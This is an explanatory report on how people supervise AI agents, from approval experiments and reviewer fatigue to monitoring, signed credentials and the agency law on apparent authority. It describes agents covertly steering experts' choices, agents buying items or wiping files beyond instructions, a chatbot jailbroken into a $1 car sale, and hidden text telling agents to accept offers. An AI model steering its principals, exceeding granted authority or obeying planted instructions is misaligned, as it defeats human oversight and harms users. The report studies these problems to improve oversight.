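| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 on average | 39.6% (97 of 245) | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The reviewing model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, so every one that ran in the second group ran because a person had approved it. If the software had blocked everything the model referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the user needed.

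The people with standing rules had thought about their limits in advance, yet they blocked the least. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". They were asked about 199 excess actions under the "ask" rules and approved 133. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Private information is the clearest case. Neither of the two actions in that category was part of the task, so a "never" rule would not have interfered with it. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never". Another 23 chose "ask", then approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages.

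Yan concludes that "ask" can look like a cautious middle option even though it leaves the decision open. The participants may have had good reason to leave it open, because they were setting general rules without knowing which requests would follow. A rule such as "never spend money", for example, would have blocked the ride to the airport.

It is less clear why people with standing rules approved 67% of the excess actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Part of the gap could be due to selection. People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no requests from it, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain the lower blocking rate for the whole group, since that rate includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Setting rules may have made people feel protected and so less careful, although Yan did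 not collect their reasons. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

### What the blocking rates measure

Participants in the experiment could not lose money or have their real messages read. They received $10 for about 11 minutes of work, and those who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each decision. People might be more careful with their own bank accounts, or less careful after using an agent for months without trouble.

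The groups were also small. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less than approving everything, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32 points. The gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points but was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Recruitment is another weakness. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it had fewer members. These later recruits might have differed from the others, so Yan repeated the analysis on only the people who had joined before the change. The gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of those people had set standing rules.

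The experiment also can't show how many approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as excessive if the original task did not require it, but participants could still want it. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport, which counted as excessive but seems sensible. In agency law, a principal who says yes to such a proposal gives the agent authority it lacked. Excluding the phone call, people asked to approve each action still accepted 32% of the excess actions they saw, and people with standing rules accepted 61%.

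Some approvals contradicted what participants had said a few minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them whether an assistant should do various things automatically, after asking, or never. Participants in the standing-rules group later received 56 requests for excess actions they had said an assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them. Some may have reconsidered when they saw the details, since $12 of insurance is easier to accept than an unspecified purchase. Others may not have connected the request with their earlier answer.

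The 59.6% therefore does not measure d, the chance that a question catches an action an informed principal would refuse. The true value of d for these participants could be higher, because they probably wanted some of the actions they approved.

### A reviewer who gets tired

Eighteen requests take a couple of minutes, but a programmer who works with an agent all day may receive hundreds. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what could happen if reviewers become less reliable as requests accumulate. The reviewer in the model catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one is

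r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (load − capacity))

where load is the number of requests the reviewer has received so far. With a capacity of 25, the chance at the 50th request is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so the reviewer misses half of the dangerous actions at that point. By the 65th request r has fallen to 0.2, and it stays there.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because the software scored it too low or because the reviewer was tired. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second.

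When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, the safest threshold sent them 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software sent everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. Sending everything was still worse when the reviewer had a capacity of 50, with 39% of dangerous actions getting through, compared with 22% at the best threshold.

No person reviewed anything in this simulation, and the formula represents the tired reviewer. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers and compared their opinions about which actions were risky. They disagreed a good deal, with the "pragmatic" reviewer calling 87 of the 125 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45.

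Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from assuming that reliability falls in this way. If real reviewers stayed alert for all 125 requests, asking about everything would be safest. The formula also leaves out rest, so a reviewer in the model is as tired after a break as before it. The model does show that "when in doubt, ask" can be unsafe advice if people tire quickly enough.

Yan's experiment neither confirms nor refutes this. The people who received the most requests blocked the most excess actions, which looks like evidence against fatigue. But they received only 18 requests, too few to tire Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25.

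### Damaged files and experienced users

Evidence from real use suggests that many people stop reviewing requests altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of AI agents misusing access to files. Some reports described losses, such as wiped drives, and others weaknesses that could lead to a loss. The researchers judged that user review had contributed to 105 of the cases.

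In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting that programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the request gave the user too little information, and a few cases had both problems. One request showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run anything in the file, so even a careful user could have learned almost nothing about its effects from reading it.

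The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely publish accounts of an agent asking a sensible question and getting a sensible answer. They do show that better-worded requests would help only some users, because many others had already switched the requests off. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to users otherwise having to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

Anthropic has measured the same shift among users of Claude Code. According to Blockchain News, new users let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. CFA UK's summary of the research, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reports that the time Claude worked before stopping in the longest sessions rose from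 under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

These numbers don't show that experienced users have become careless, or that they have found a better way to supervise. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt, so interruptions should increase once approvals stop. People who had bad experiences may also have quit long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so part of the change may be people adjusting the product to their preferences.

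Even users who keep approval switched on seldom refuse. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports 97% for single commands. Like the benefits officer's acceptance of all 240 recommendations, these rates mean little unless we know how many of the requests should have been refused.

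### Formal and real authority

A person can approve every decision and still have little influence over any of them. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). The owner of the bicycle shop has formal authority over the supply contract, but if the owner signs whatever the agent recommends, the agent has the real authority.

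In a simplified version of their model, the principal learns enough to choose independently with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal makes the choice. If only the agent is informed, the principal accepts its proposal, because the alternative is to choose blindly or do nothing. The agent therefore has real authority over this share of decisions:

(1 − E) × e

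If the shop owner properly studies one proposal in ten and the agent has the relevant information for nine in ten, the agent effectively makes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the decisions, even if the owner approves every proposal.

Accepting an agent's proposals unread is often sensible, because it gives better results than refusing them unread as long as the agent's aims mostly match the principal's. It is dangerous when their aims differ, because the principal can't detect the difference without doing the work the agent was supposed to save.

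An Anthropic trial created such a difference on purpose. The trial comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), which examined how AI agents influence experts' judgement calls in research. Pistillo and colleagues report that 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour, although they were free to choose differently.

How worrying the 86% is depends on how often people would have chosen the favoured option without the agent, which Pistillo and colleagues do not report. If the two options were equally attractive, people would have picked the favoured one about half the time, so the agent would have changed many decisions. If most experts preferred that option anyway, the agent may have changed few.

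The trial matters for shopping agents as well as research, because a provider that earns fees from certain sellers could have its agent describe their offers most favorably. The owner would still approve the purchase, but the provider would have had much of the control over what was chosen. An approval step that shows the owner only the agent's account of the choice can't correct this.

Real authority may also move towards the agent over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. A programmer who only approves code, for example, gets less practice at finding mistakes in it. The argument builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails, which she called an irony of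 automation. In the economists' model, this means that E falls as the principal uses the agent more.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the models may learn to write confident summaries that discourage questions.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. Authorising those steps is harder, but people may still get better at it. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their evidence concerns chatbots or other kinds of automation. Long studies of people supervising agents would provide better evidence than these comparisons.

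### Asking less often

If Turan's assumption about fatigue is right, people who get fewer requests will give each one more attention. But Yan's results suggest that cutting the number isn't enough. Standing rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11 per person, and participants still approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw.

The benefit depends on what happens to the actions the agent doesn't ask about. Removing permissions the task doesn't need is the most dependable choice, because it works even when the principal isn't paying attention. In Yan's experiment, this would have stopped the agent from reading any bank transactions or private messages without blocking any useful action.

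Software can also make it unnecessary for agents to ask about file changes by making mistakes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate layer, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from the user.

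This shows that the agent can do its work with fewer interruptions, but not whether people read the final list of changes carefully. They could also approve a list of 200 altered files by reflex. YoloFS still has to ask before an agent opens sensitive files, because once the agent has read a password, that can't be undone.

Weak review is a reason to drop minor questions, but not major ones. In the invented figures for the inner-tube contract, even the poor request, with its 10% chance of alerting the owner, was worth far more than the $5 cost of asking. But an owner who misses nine mistakes in ten also needs some other protection, such as a limit on total commitments.

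AI companies have cut review by their own staff much further. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after software has filtered and summarised the rest. The filter largely determines what these readers can discover, however alert they may be.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

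An organisation can test its reviewers by slipping in a few proposals that it knows are wrong. The US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners this way, projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray feeds and recording how many they spot. Clinical laboratories must likewise process samples for which only the examiner knows the correct results.

Planting errors among an agent's requests tests whether a reviewer catches mistakes, which the approval rate alone doesn't show. A reviewer who approves eight out of ten planted errors is clearly missing mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of duties or retraining.

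The test needs enough planted errors to be informative. A reviewer who misses half of all errors has a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching ten out of ten. The software must also block any planted action that the reviewer approves.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests using planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers do on ordinary days, because people who suspect a test tend to be more careful. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge reviewers' performance instead of improving the system. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors and check everything else less carefully.

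Airports and laboratories have long used planted errors, but there is little experience of using them with AI agents. Apollo Research has inserted failures into real records of agents' work to test the automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind these automated ones, and Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review. Planted errors are a good way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but they have not yet been shown to make reviewers better at it.

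The method suits a company with many reviewers better than a shop with one owner. A provider could send occasional test requests to customers who agree to them, but an owner who has just refused a fake contract may resent the interruption.

### Separate reviewers and earlier decisions

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who reviews an agent's work not be someone who benefits when it goes through. Unlike a colleague from finance, a sales manager who earns a bonus on new contracts has a reason to approve what an AI sales agent proposes. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and giving them breaks, so that nobody spends all day approving.

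The case for a separate reviewer is mostly common sense and experience from other fields, since none of the three designs in Yan's experiment included a second person. A separate reviewer may also know less about the task. In the economists' terms, removing a conflict of interest achieves little if it lowers E, because an impartial reviewer who doesn't understand the contract will still accept the agent's recommendation.

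In a personal choice, a separate reviewer's approval can't replace the principal's any more than a second model's can.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest recording a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which is more practical for a principal who works alone. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, which may have contributed to the 86% in Anthropic's trial. Recording a view takes effort, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so it is probably worth reserving for large decisions. An owner who has written "monthly orders, no long commitments" before the supplier's offer arrives can check the offer against that note, even when busy.

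## When third parties may rely on an AI agent

The bicycle shop's owner set a $2,000 limit that the supplier never heard about. Even if the year's contract went beyond the agent's actual authority, apparent authority could still bind the shop to it.

### How apparent authority arises

Section 2.03 of the Restatement of Agency describes apparent authority as the power of "an agent or other actor" to affect a principal's legal relations with a third party. The third party must reasonably believe that the actor has authority, and the belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", which are anything the principal says or does that shows others what it wants.

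A principal can indicate that an agent has authority without speaking to the third party. A job title, a record of paid invoices, or silence may be enough. In the English case *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director hired architects while acting as managing director, a post to which the board had never appointed him. The company had to pay the architects because the board knew he was acting in that role and let him continue.

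The third party must know what the principal said or did to indicate the agent's authority, and must draw a reasonable conclusion from it. If the shop's owner had told a tyre dealer that the AI agent handled all purchasing, the inner-tube supplier couldn't rely on that statement unless it had heard about it. The supplier also loses its protection if it knows about the limit on the agent's authority, or if something about the deal should have prompted it to ask. Under the Restatement, a third party that meets these conditions can enforce the contract even if it hasn't shipped anything yet.

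The words "or other actor" extend the doctrine to people who aren't really agents, such as a company's former buyer whose suppliers don't know he or she was dismissed. It is unsettled whether the words also cover software. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which the law firm Baker McKenzie cites, a court can't reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts must still decide when an action is attributable. A court that treated the AI agent as a tool would not need apparent authority, but one that let owners argue that their software exceeded its instructions would need that doctrine or a similar rule to protect outsiders.

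### Rules that outsiders haven't heard of

Suppose the owner had told the agent to ask before signing anything longer than a month. If the agent signed anyway, it would have acted without actual authority, but the supplier could still claim apparent authority, because an instruction it didn't know about couldn't have changed what it believed. The instruction protects the owner against the supplier only if software enforces it before the agent accepts, or if somebody tells the supplier. A line at the bottom of every order saying "Contracts longer than one month need the owner's signature" would be enough.

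The same problem arises when the owner withdraws the agent's authority. If the owner tells the agent on Monday to stop buying and it places another order on Tuesday, the supplier may be able to hold the shop to that order, because apparent authority lasts as long as the supplier can reasonably believe the agent still has authority. A declined card might prompt the supplier to ask what had changed, but a supplier that invoices the shop monthly would get no such warning. An owner who withdraws an agent's authority should therefore also tell the businesses it dealt with.

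### The agent's word and the agent's job

An agent can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it. If the shop's agent writes "I can sign for up to $20,000", the supplier has only the agent's word, and the owner has said or done nothing to suggest that the agent has that authority. If the agent's claim were enough, any stranger with an email account could commit the shop to a contract. The rule makes even more sense for language models, because a model that lacks information about the limits of its authority may guess confidently when a seller asks about them.

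However, giving an agent a job can be a manifestation. A company that puts an AI agent on its website to quote prices is showing customers that it stands behind those prices. Baker McKenzie expects disputes to depend on practical matters such as the credentials and system access a company gave its agent, and how it presented the agent's authority to third parties.

An agent's job also limits what outsiders can reasonably believe it is authorized to do. A customer may trust a sales agent's offer of 10% off a bicycle, but not an offer to sell a $900 bicycle for $1. In 2023, a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with anything he said, then got it to accept his offer of $1 for a Tahoe. He could hardly have believed that the dealer had approved the price.

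In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. This ruling is narrower than the principle it is often cited to prove, that companies must honour what their AI agents promise. Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and according to the airline's chatbot, customers could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another.

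The tribunal did not decide whether the chatbot had authority to grant a discount. A successful claim of apparent authority gives the third party the deal it thought it had made, while a claim of negligent misrepresentation compensates it for relying on a false statement. Moffatt would have received about the same amount either way. For the inner-tube supplier, the amounts could differ greatly, because a misrepresentation claim might recover only the cost of a wasted delivery instead of the profit on a year's sales. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

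### Four paid orders and a year's contract

The supplier would argue that the owner put the agent in charge of buying inner tubes and paid for four orders in a row. The contract was for the same product, and businesses often buy supplies by the year. Nobody had mentioned a limit, and the supplier had no way to inspect the agent's instructions. If the owner wanted to approve long contracts, they could have told the supplier.

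The owner would reply that paying for four small orders shows only that the agent was allowed to place small orders. The contract was much larger and removed the shop's freedom to stop buying. The supplier had also seen how much the shop normally ordered, so a contract for far more should have made it wonder whether the owner had agreed, and it could have found out by phoning. If the supplier knew it was dealing with software, it had another reason to call, since AI agents are known to accept bad offers.

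The owner has the better argument here, though other facts could change the result. The four payments are good evidence of authority to place a fifth order, perhaps even a somewhat larger one, but they are weaker evidence of authority to make a long commitment, which is a different kind of decision.

| Additional fact | Effect on the supplier's claim |
|---|---|
| The owner introduced the agent as the shop's purchasing manager | Stronger, because people in that job often sign supply contracts |
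| The shop had already honoured a six-month contract that the agent signed | Much stronger, because the owner had accepted the same kind of commitment |
| Every order carried a notice that long contracts need the owner's signature | It fails, because the supplier knew about the limit |
| The offer contained hidden text instructing AI agents to accept it | It fails, because a seller who manipulates an agent can't reasonably believe that its principal agreed |

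If the supplier also uses an AI agent, it may be that nobody at the supplier held any relevant belief when the agents made the contract. A court could ask what the supplier's staff would reasonably have concluded from the information in their system. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about automated trading, the majority had a similar problem in deciding whether one side had known of the other's mistake, and looked at what the programmer of the trading software had known.

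### Lawyers who settle without authority

Settlements negotiated by lawyers are a hard case for apparent authority. Under legal ethics rules, the client decides whether to settle, but the other side normally deals only with the lawyer. If the lawyer accepts an offer without the client's approval, a court must either hold the client to the settlement or let the case continue when the other side thought it was over.

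Many American courts require a lawyer to have actual authority to settle a case. In *Reutzel v. Douglas* (2005), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that the client must give this authority expressly. On this view, hiring a lawyer shows the other side only that the lawyer will conduct the case. Opposing lawyers know the ethics rules, so they know that the lawyer has to ask the client before settling.

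In *Brumbelow v. N. Propane Gas Co.* (1983), a plaintiff's lawyer accepted a settlement offer, and the plaintiff then denied ever consenting. Georgia's highest court held that opponents may treat a lawyer's authority as complete unless the client has limited it and someone has told them about the limit. The settlement therefore binds the client, whose remedy is against the lawyer. Go Syfert, which reports the case and its later history, lists federal decisions that still cited it in 2025.

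The Eleventh Circuit's *Hayes v. National Service Industries* (1999) shows how strictly a court can hold a principal to an agent's agreement. Robin Hayes had sued her employer for wrongful dismissal. Her lawyer told the company's lawyer that she had authorized him to settle for $15,000, but she said she hadn't. The federal appeals court applied Georgia law and enforced the settlement without deciding whether she had. The lawyer's assurance alone could not create apparent authority, but in Georgia a client creates it by having a lawyer represent her in the case.

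Clients in Georgia can't rely on a private contract to prevent their lawyers from binding them to a settlement they didn't approve. In *Vandiver v. McFarland*, the fee agreement barred the lawyers from settling without the clients' consent, much like an instruction telling an AI agent to ask first. The trial court still found that the lawyers had apparent authority to settle.

Courts in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result for Brenda Makins, who had sued the city after losing her job in its prison service. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Makins v. District of Columbia* (2002), her lawyer, John Harrison, left a settlement conference with his cell phone. He returned a few minutes later and said that $99,000 would be fine, but that his client wanted her records to show she had resigned. Neither the city's lawyer nor the magistrate spoke to Makins, who later denied agreeing to the terms.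 A federal trial judge enforced the settlement on the basis of apparent authority.

The federal appeals court asked the D.C. Court of Appeals, the city's highest court, whether local law allowed this. In 2004, that court answered no. According to LexPlug's *Makins v. District of Columbia*, sending a lawyer to negotiate does not by itself give the lawyer apparent authority to accept a final settlement. The other side's belief that the lawyer has this authority must rest on something the client said or did.

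The ruling does not require actual authority in every case. According to the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Makins v. District of Columbia* (2004), an earlier panel had given the same answer for reasons that arguably left no room for apparent authority at such conferences, but the full court withdrew that decision. Judge Ruiz stressed in a separate opinion that apparent authority can still bind a client if the facts support it. If Makins had told the city's lawyer that Harrison would decide for her, the result might have been different.

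Georgia's rule makes settlements dependable and spares courts from investigating private conversations between clients and lawyers. But it assumes the client can recover the loss from the lawyer. The user of an AI agent may have nobody to recover it from, so the same rule would be harsher on the user if the agent accepted a bad offer. The approach in *Makins* suits AI agents better. A user who lets an agent haggle over a price has shown the seller that the agent is allowed to negotiate, and the seller can ask the user to confirm the deal before treating it as final.

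### The brewers' secret limit

An outsider may not know that an agent is involved. In the English case *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), Humble managed a pub owned by a firm of brewers. His name was over the door and on the licence, so people who dealt with him took him for the owner. The brewers had told him to buy only bottled ales and mineral water from outside suppliers. But he bought cigars and Bovril, a meat extract, on credit from Watteau, who sued the brewers when he discovered that they owned the pub.

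The brewers had to pay. Watteau couldn't claim apparent authority, because he had never heard of them and so couldn't have relied on anything they did. The court held that a principal is responsible for purchases that such a manager would usually make, whatever secret limits the principal has set. Critics object that Watteau had trusted only Humble, so he was simply lucky to get a second party to sue. Supporters answer that the brewers ran a business through Humble and shouldn't be able to keep the profits while using a private instruction to avoid the bills. The Restatement includes a similar rule for hidden principals.

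When an AI agent shops through its user's account, the seller may not know that an agent is involved either. The seller sees an order from a known customer and assumes that the customer placed it. This seller has a stronger claim than Watteau did, because it knows the principal and relies on the principal's own account. A user who gives an agent a password can't expect the seller to know that the agent is using it, or that the agent was only supposed to compare prices.

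### Who could have prevented the misunderstanding most cheaply

The economist Eric Rasmusen offered an explanation for these rules in *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2004). If a principal and a third party misunderstand an agent's authority, the loss should fall on whichever of them could have prevented the misunderstanding with less effort or expense, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one.

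Suppose a supplier has 300 customers, each with an AI agent that places 50 small orders a year, and a phone call or short message costs $5 in somebody's time. Calling the owner about each of the 15,000 orders would cost the supplier $75,000 a year. If each owner instead told the supplier once about the agent's limits, the owners would spend $1,500 in total. Because the owners can prevent misunderstandings about routine orders more cheaply, they should bear the loss when an agent exceeds a limit they didn't disclose.

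Year-long contracts are much rarer. If the supplier signs 20 a year, calling those owners costs $100, while warnings from all 300 owners would still cost $1,500. The supplier should therefore bear the loss if it doesn't call. These figures are invented, but they lead to the same result as apparent authority. The shop is responsible for a fifth small order but probably not for the year-long contract.

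The owner could also have prevented the loss with a checkpoint for long contracts, which would take about as little effort as the supplier's call. This is a good argument for making the shop pay, especially if its software offered such a checkpoint and the owner had switched it off. But a checkpoint may fail for the same reason that the agent accepted the contract. If the agent misread the contract's length, for example, it might not stop for approval, but a call from the supplier would still reach the owner.

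An agent's authority is easier to check when software can do it. If the owner's software attaches the limits to every order and the supplier's software reads them, neither has to contact the other. An owner who leaves out an important limit would then be to blame for a misunderstanding about it, and a supplier would be to blame for accepting an order that exceeds a limit it received. As such checks become normal, accepting a large order from an agent that can't prove its authority may become unreasonable. Courts shouldn't apply this standard to small suppliers that can't yet make the checks.

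### Signed credentials

This kind of proof depends on digital signatures. A person's device holds a secret key and uses it to sign an electronic document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that secret key and that nobody has changed the document since.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that lets a third party verify three facts: that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and that this person gave it permission for the action. They extend two standards that many websites already use, OAuth 2.0 for granting limited access and OpenID Connect for confirming who a user is. In the bicycle shop, it could work like this:

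1. An identity service confirms that the person logging in is the shop's owner.
2. The owner approves a credential that identifies the agent and sets its limits, such as $600 per order and no contract longer than a month. A signature links the credential to the owner.
3. The agent sends the credential to the supplier with each order.
4. The supplier's system checks the signature, makes sure that the credential hasn't expired and that the owner hasn't withdrawn it, and compares the order with the limits.
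5. If the order is outside the limits, the system rejects it or contacts the owner.

In a dispute over apparent authority, the credential would serve as the owner's manifestation of the agent's authority, so the supplier would no longer have to infer that authority from paid invoices. It would also give the supplier notice of the limits, defeating any claim to have been unaware of them. But a careless owner could be worse off, because a signed credential that allowed "all purchases from this supplier" would be much better evidence for the supplier than four paid orders.

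Credentials can also describe what an agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with an ordinary password. The portal gives the agent a patient's full records, including a video that it can't process because it handles only text. The agent suggests a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that some information went unused. A credential that described the agent as text-only would have let the portal prompt a human to watch the video.

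### Google's payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates for purchases. If the user is present, the agent fills a shopping cart and the merchant signs its contents and price. The user then checks the cart and signs it too, which creates a cart mandate approving that one purchase.

If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as the product type, the highest price and an expiry date. The agent can buy when it finds something that meets the conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present, which helps them judge the risk.

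An ordinary access token, by contrast, may contain no information about the task. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, using a token that the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer has a valid order, the provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

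To close the gap, the provider would have to turn the user's instruction into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase. The user would approve these limits before the agent started. Each system would check them before acting and keep records that reveal any later changes. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct the US standards agency NIST to find or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence connecting all the companies involved.

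### What a signature can't prove

A valid signature proves that somebody used the right key to approve a particular text, but not that the key's owner did so, since a thief could approve a mandate on a stolen phone. When the principal is a company, the supplier also needs some reason to think that whoever holds the key is authorized to make contracts on its behalf.

A signature doesn't show that the signer understood the text. People who approve an agent's requests by reflex will sign mandates by reflex too, and each mandate will later look like a deliberate decision. The signature protects the merchant, who usually can't tell a reflexive approval from a deliberate one, but it may leave the user with a purchase they would have refused if they had read the details.

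A signature also can't prove that a purchase matched the user's wishes. If someone signs an intent mandate for "a television under $500", an agent can comply by buying one that doesn't work with their games console. The software that turns instructions into limits may also misinterpret the instructions. "Keep inner tubes in stock and don't spend over $2,000" could become "inner tubes, up to $2,000 per payment", and the year's contract would satisfy those terms. The signature would then be good evidence that the owner had approved the wrong terms.

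### When a website refuses the user's agent

Users can't force a third party to deal with their AI agent, even if they have given it clear authority. The Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the courts have had to decide whether the customer's consent is enough to allow an agent to use an online shop when the shop's owner objects.

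According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) objected that this interfered with its security and that Comet gave customers worse service, for example by not offering to add products to an existing delivery. Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

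Amazon won at first, when Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' password-protected accounts in March 2026. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", which implies that the customer's consent was not enough.

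The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. It held that Perplexity probably hadn't broken the anti-hacking laws because the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users of AI agents into criminals.

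The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and it left open claims based on contract or other wrongs. It also noted Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley adds the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider communicates directly with the website. That could matter for Muse, which runs on Meta's computers instead of the user's.

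On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had started blocking Muse the evening before, and Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

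For now, a customer's consent may protect a provider like Perplexity from the anti-hacking laws, but it doesn't release the customer from a contract with Amazon. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer. If every website can ban agents in its terms, people may break contracts they have never read just by using an agent. But a website's owner also needs a way to keep out hostile software, and Amazon had made its wishes clear.

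Amazon says agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. The dispute shows a problem with signed credentials, which work only if agents identify themselves. A shop that recognises an AI agent can check its authority but can also turn it away, so a provider that expects a refusal has a reason to keep its agent anonymous.

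## Who bears the loss when an AI agent decides without approval

Suppose the bicycle shop had employed a human buyer who signed the year's contract for inner tubes without authority. If the supplier could rely on apparent authority, the shop would have to honour the contract, but the owner could claim the loss from the buyer for exceeding instructions. If the supplier couldn't rely on it, the shop would owe nothing and the supplier could sue the buyer. In both cases, the law puts the loss on the person who made the unauthorised decision.

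The supplier's claim rests on the implied warranty of authority. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement of Agency, anyone who makes a contract in someone else's name implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. If they don't, they must compensate the third party for its losses, including the profit it expected. Ham, who writes a blog on American law, notes that even an agent who made an innocent mistake is liable. The claim fails if the agent said it was making no such promise, if the third party knew the agent lacked authority, or if the principal ratifies the contract.

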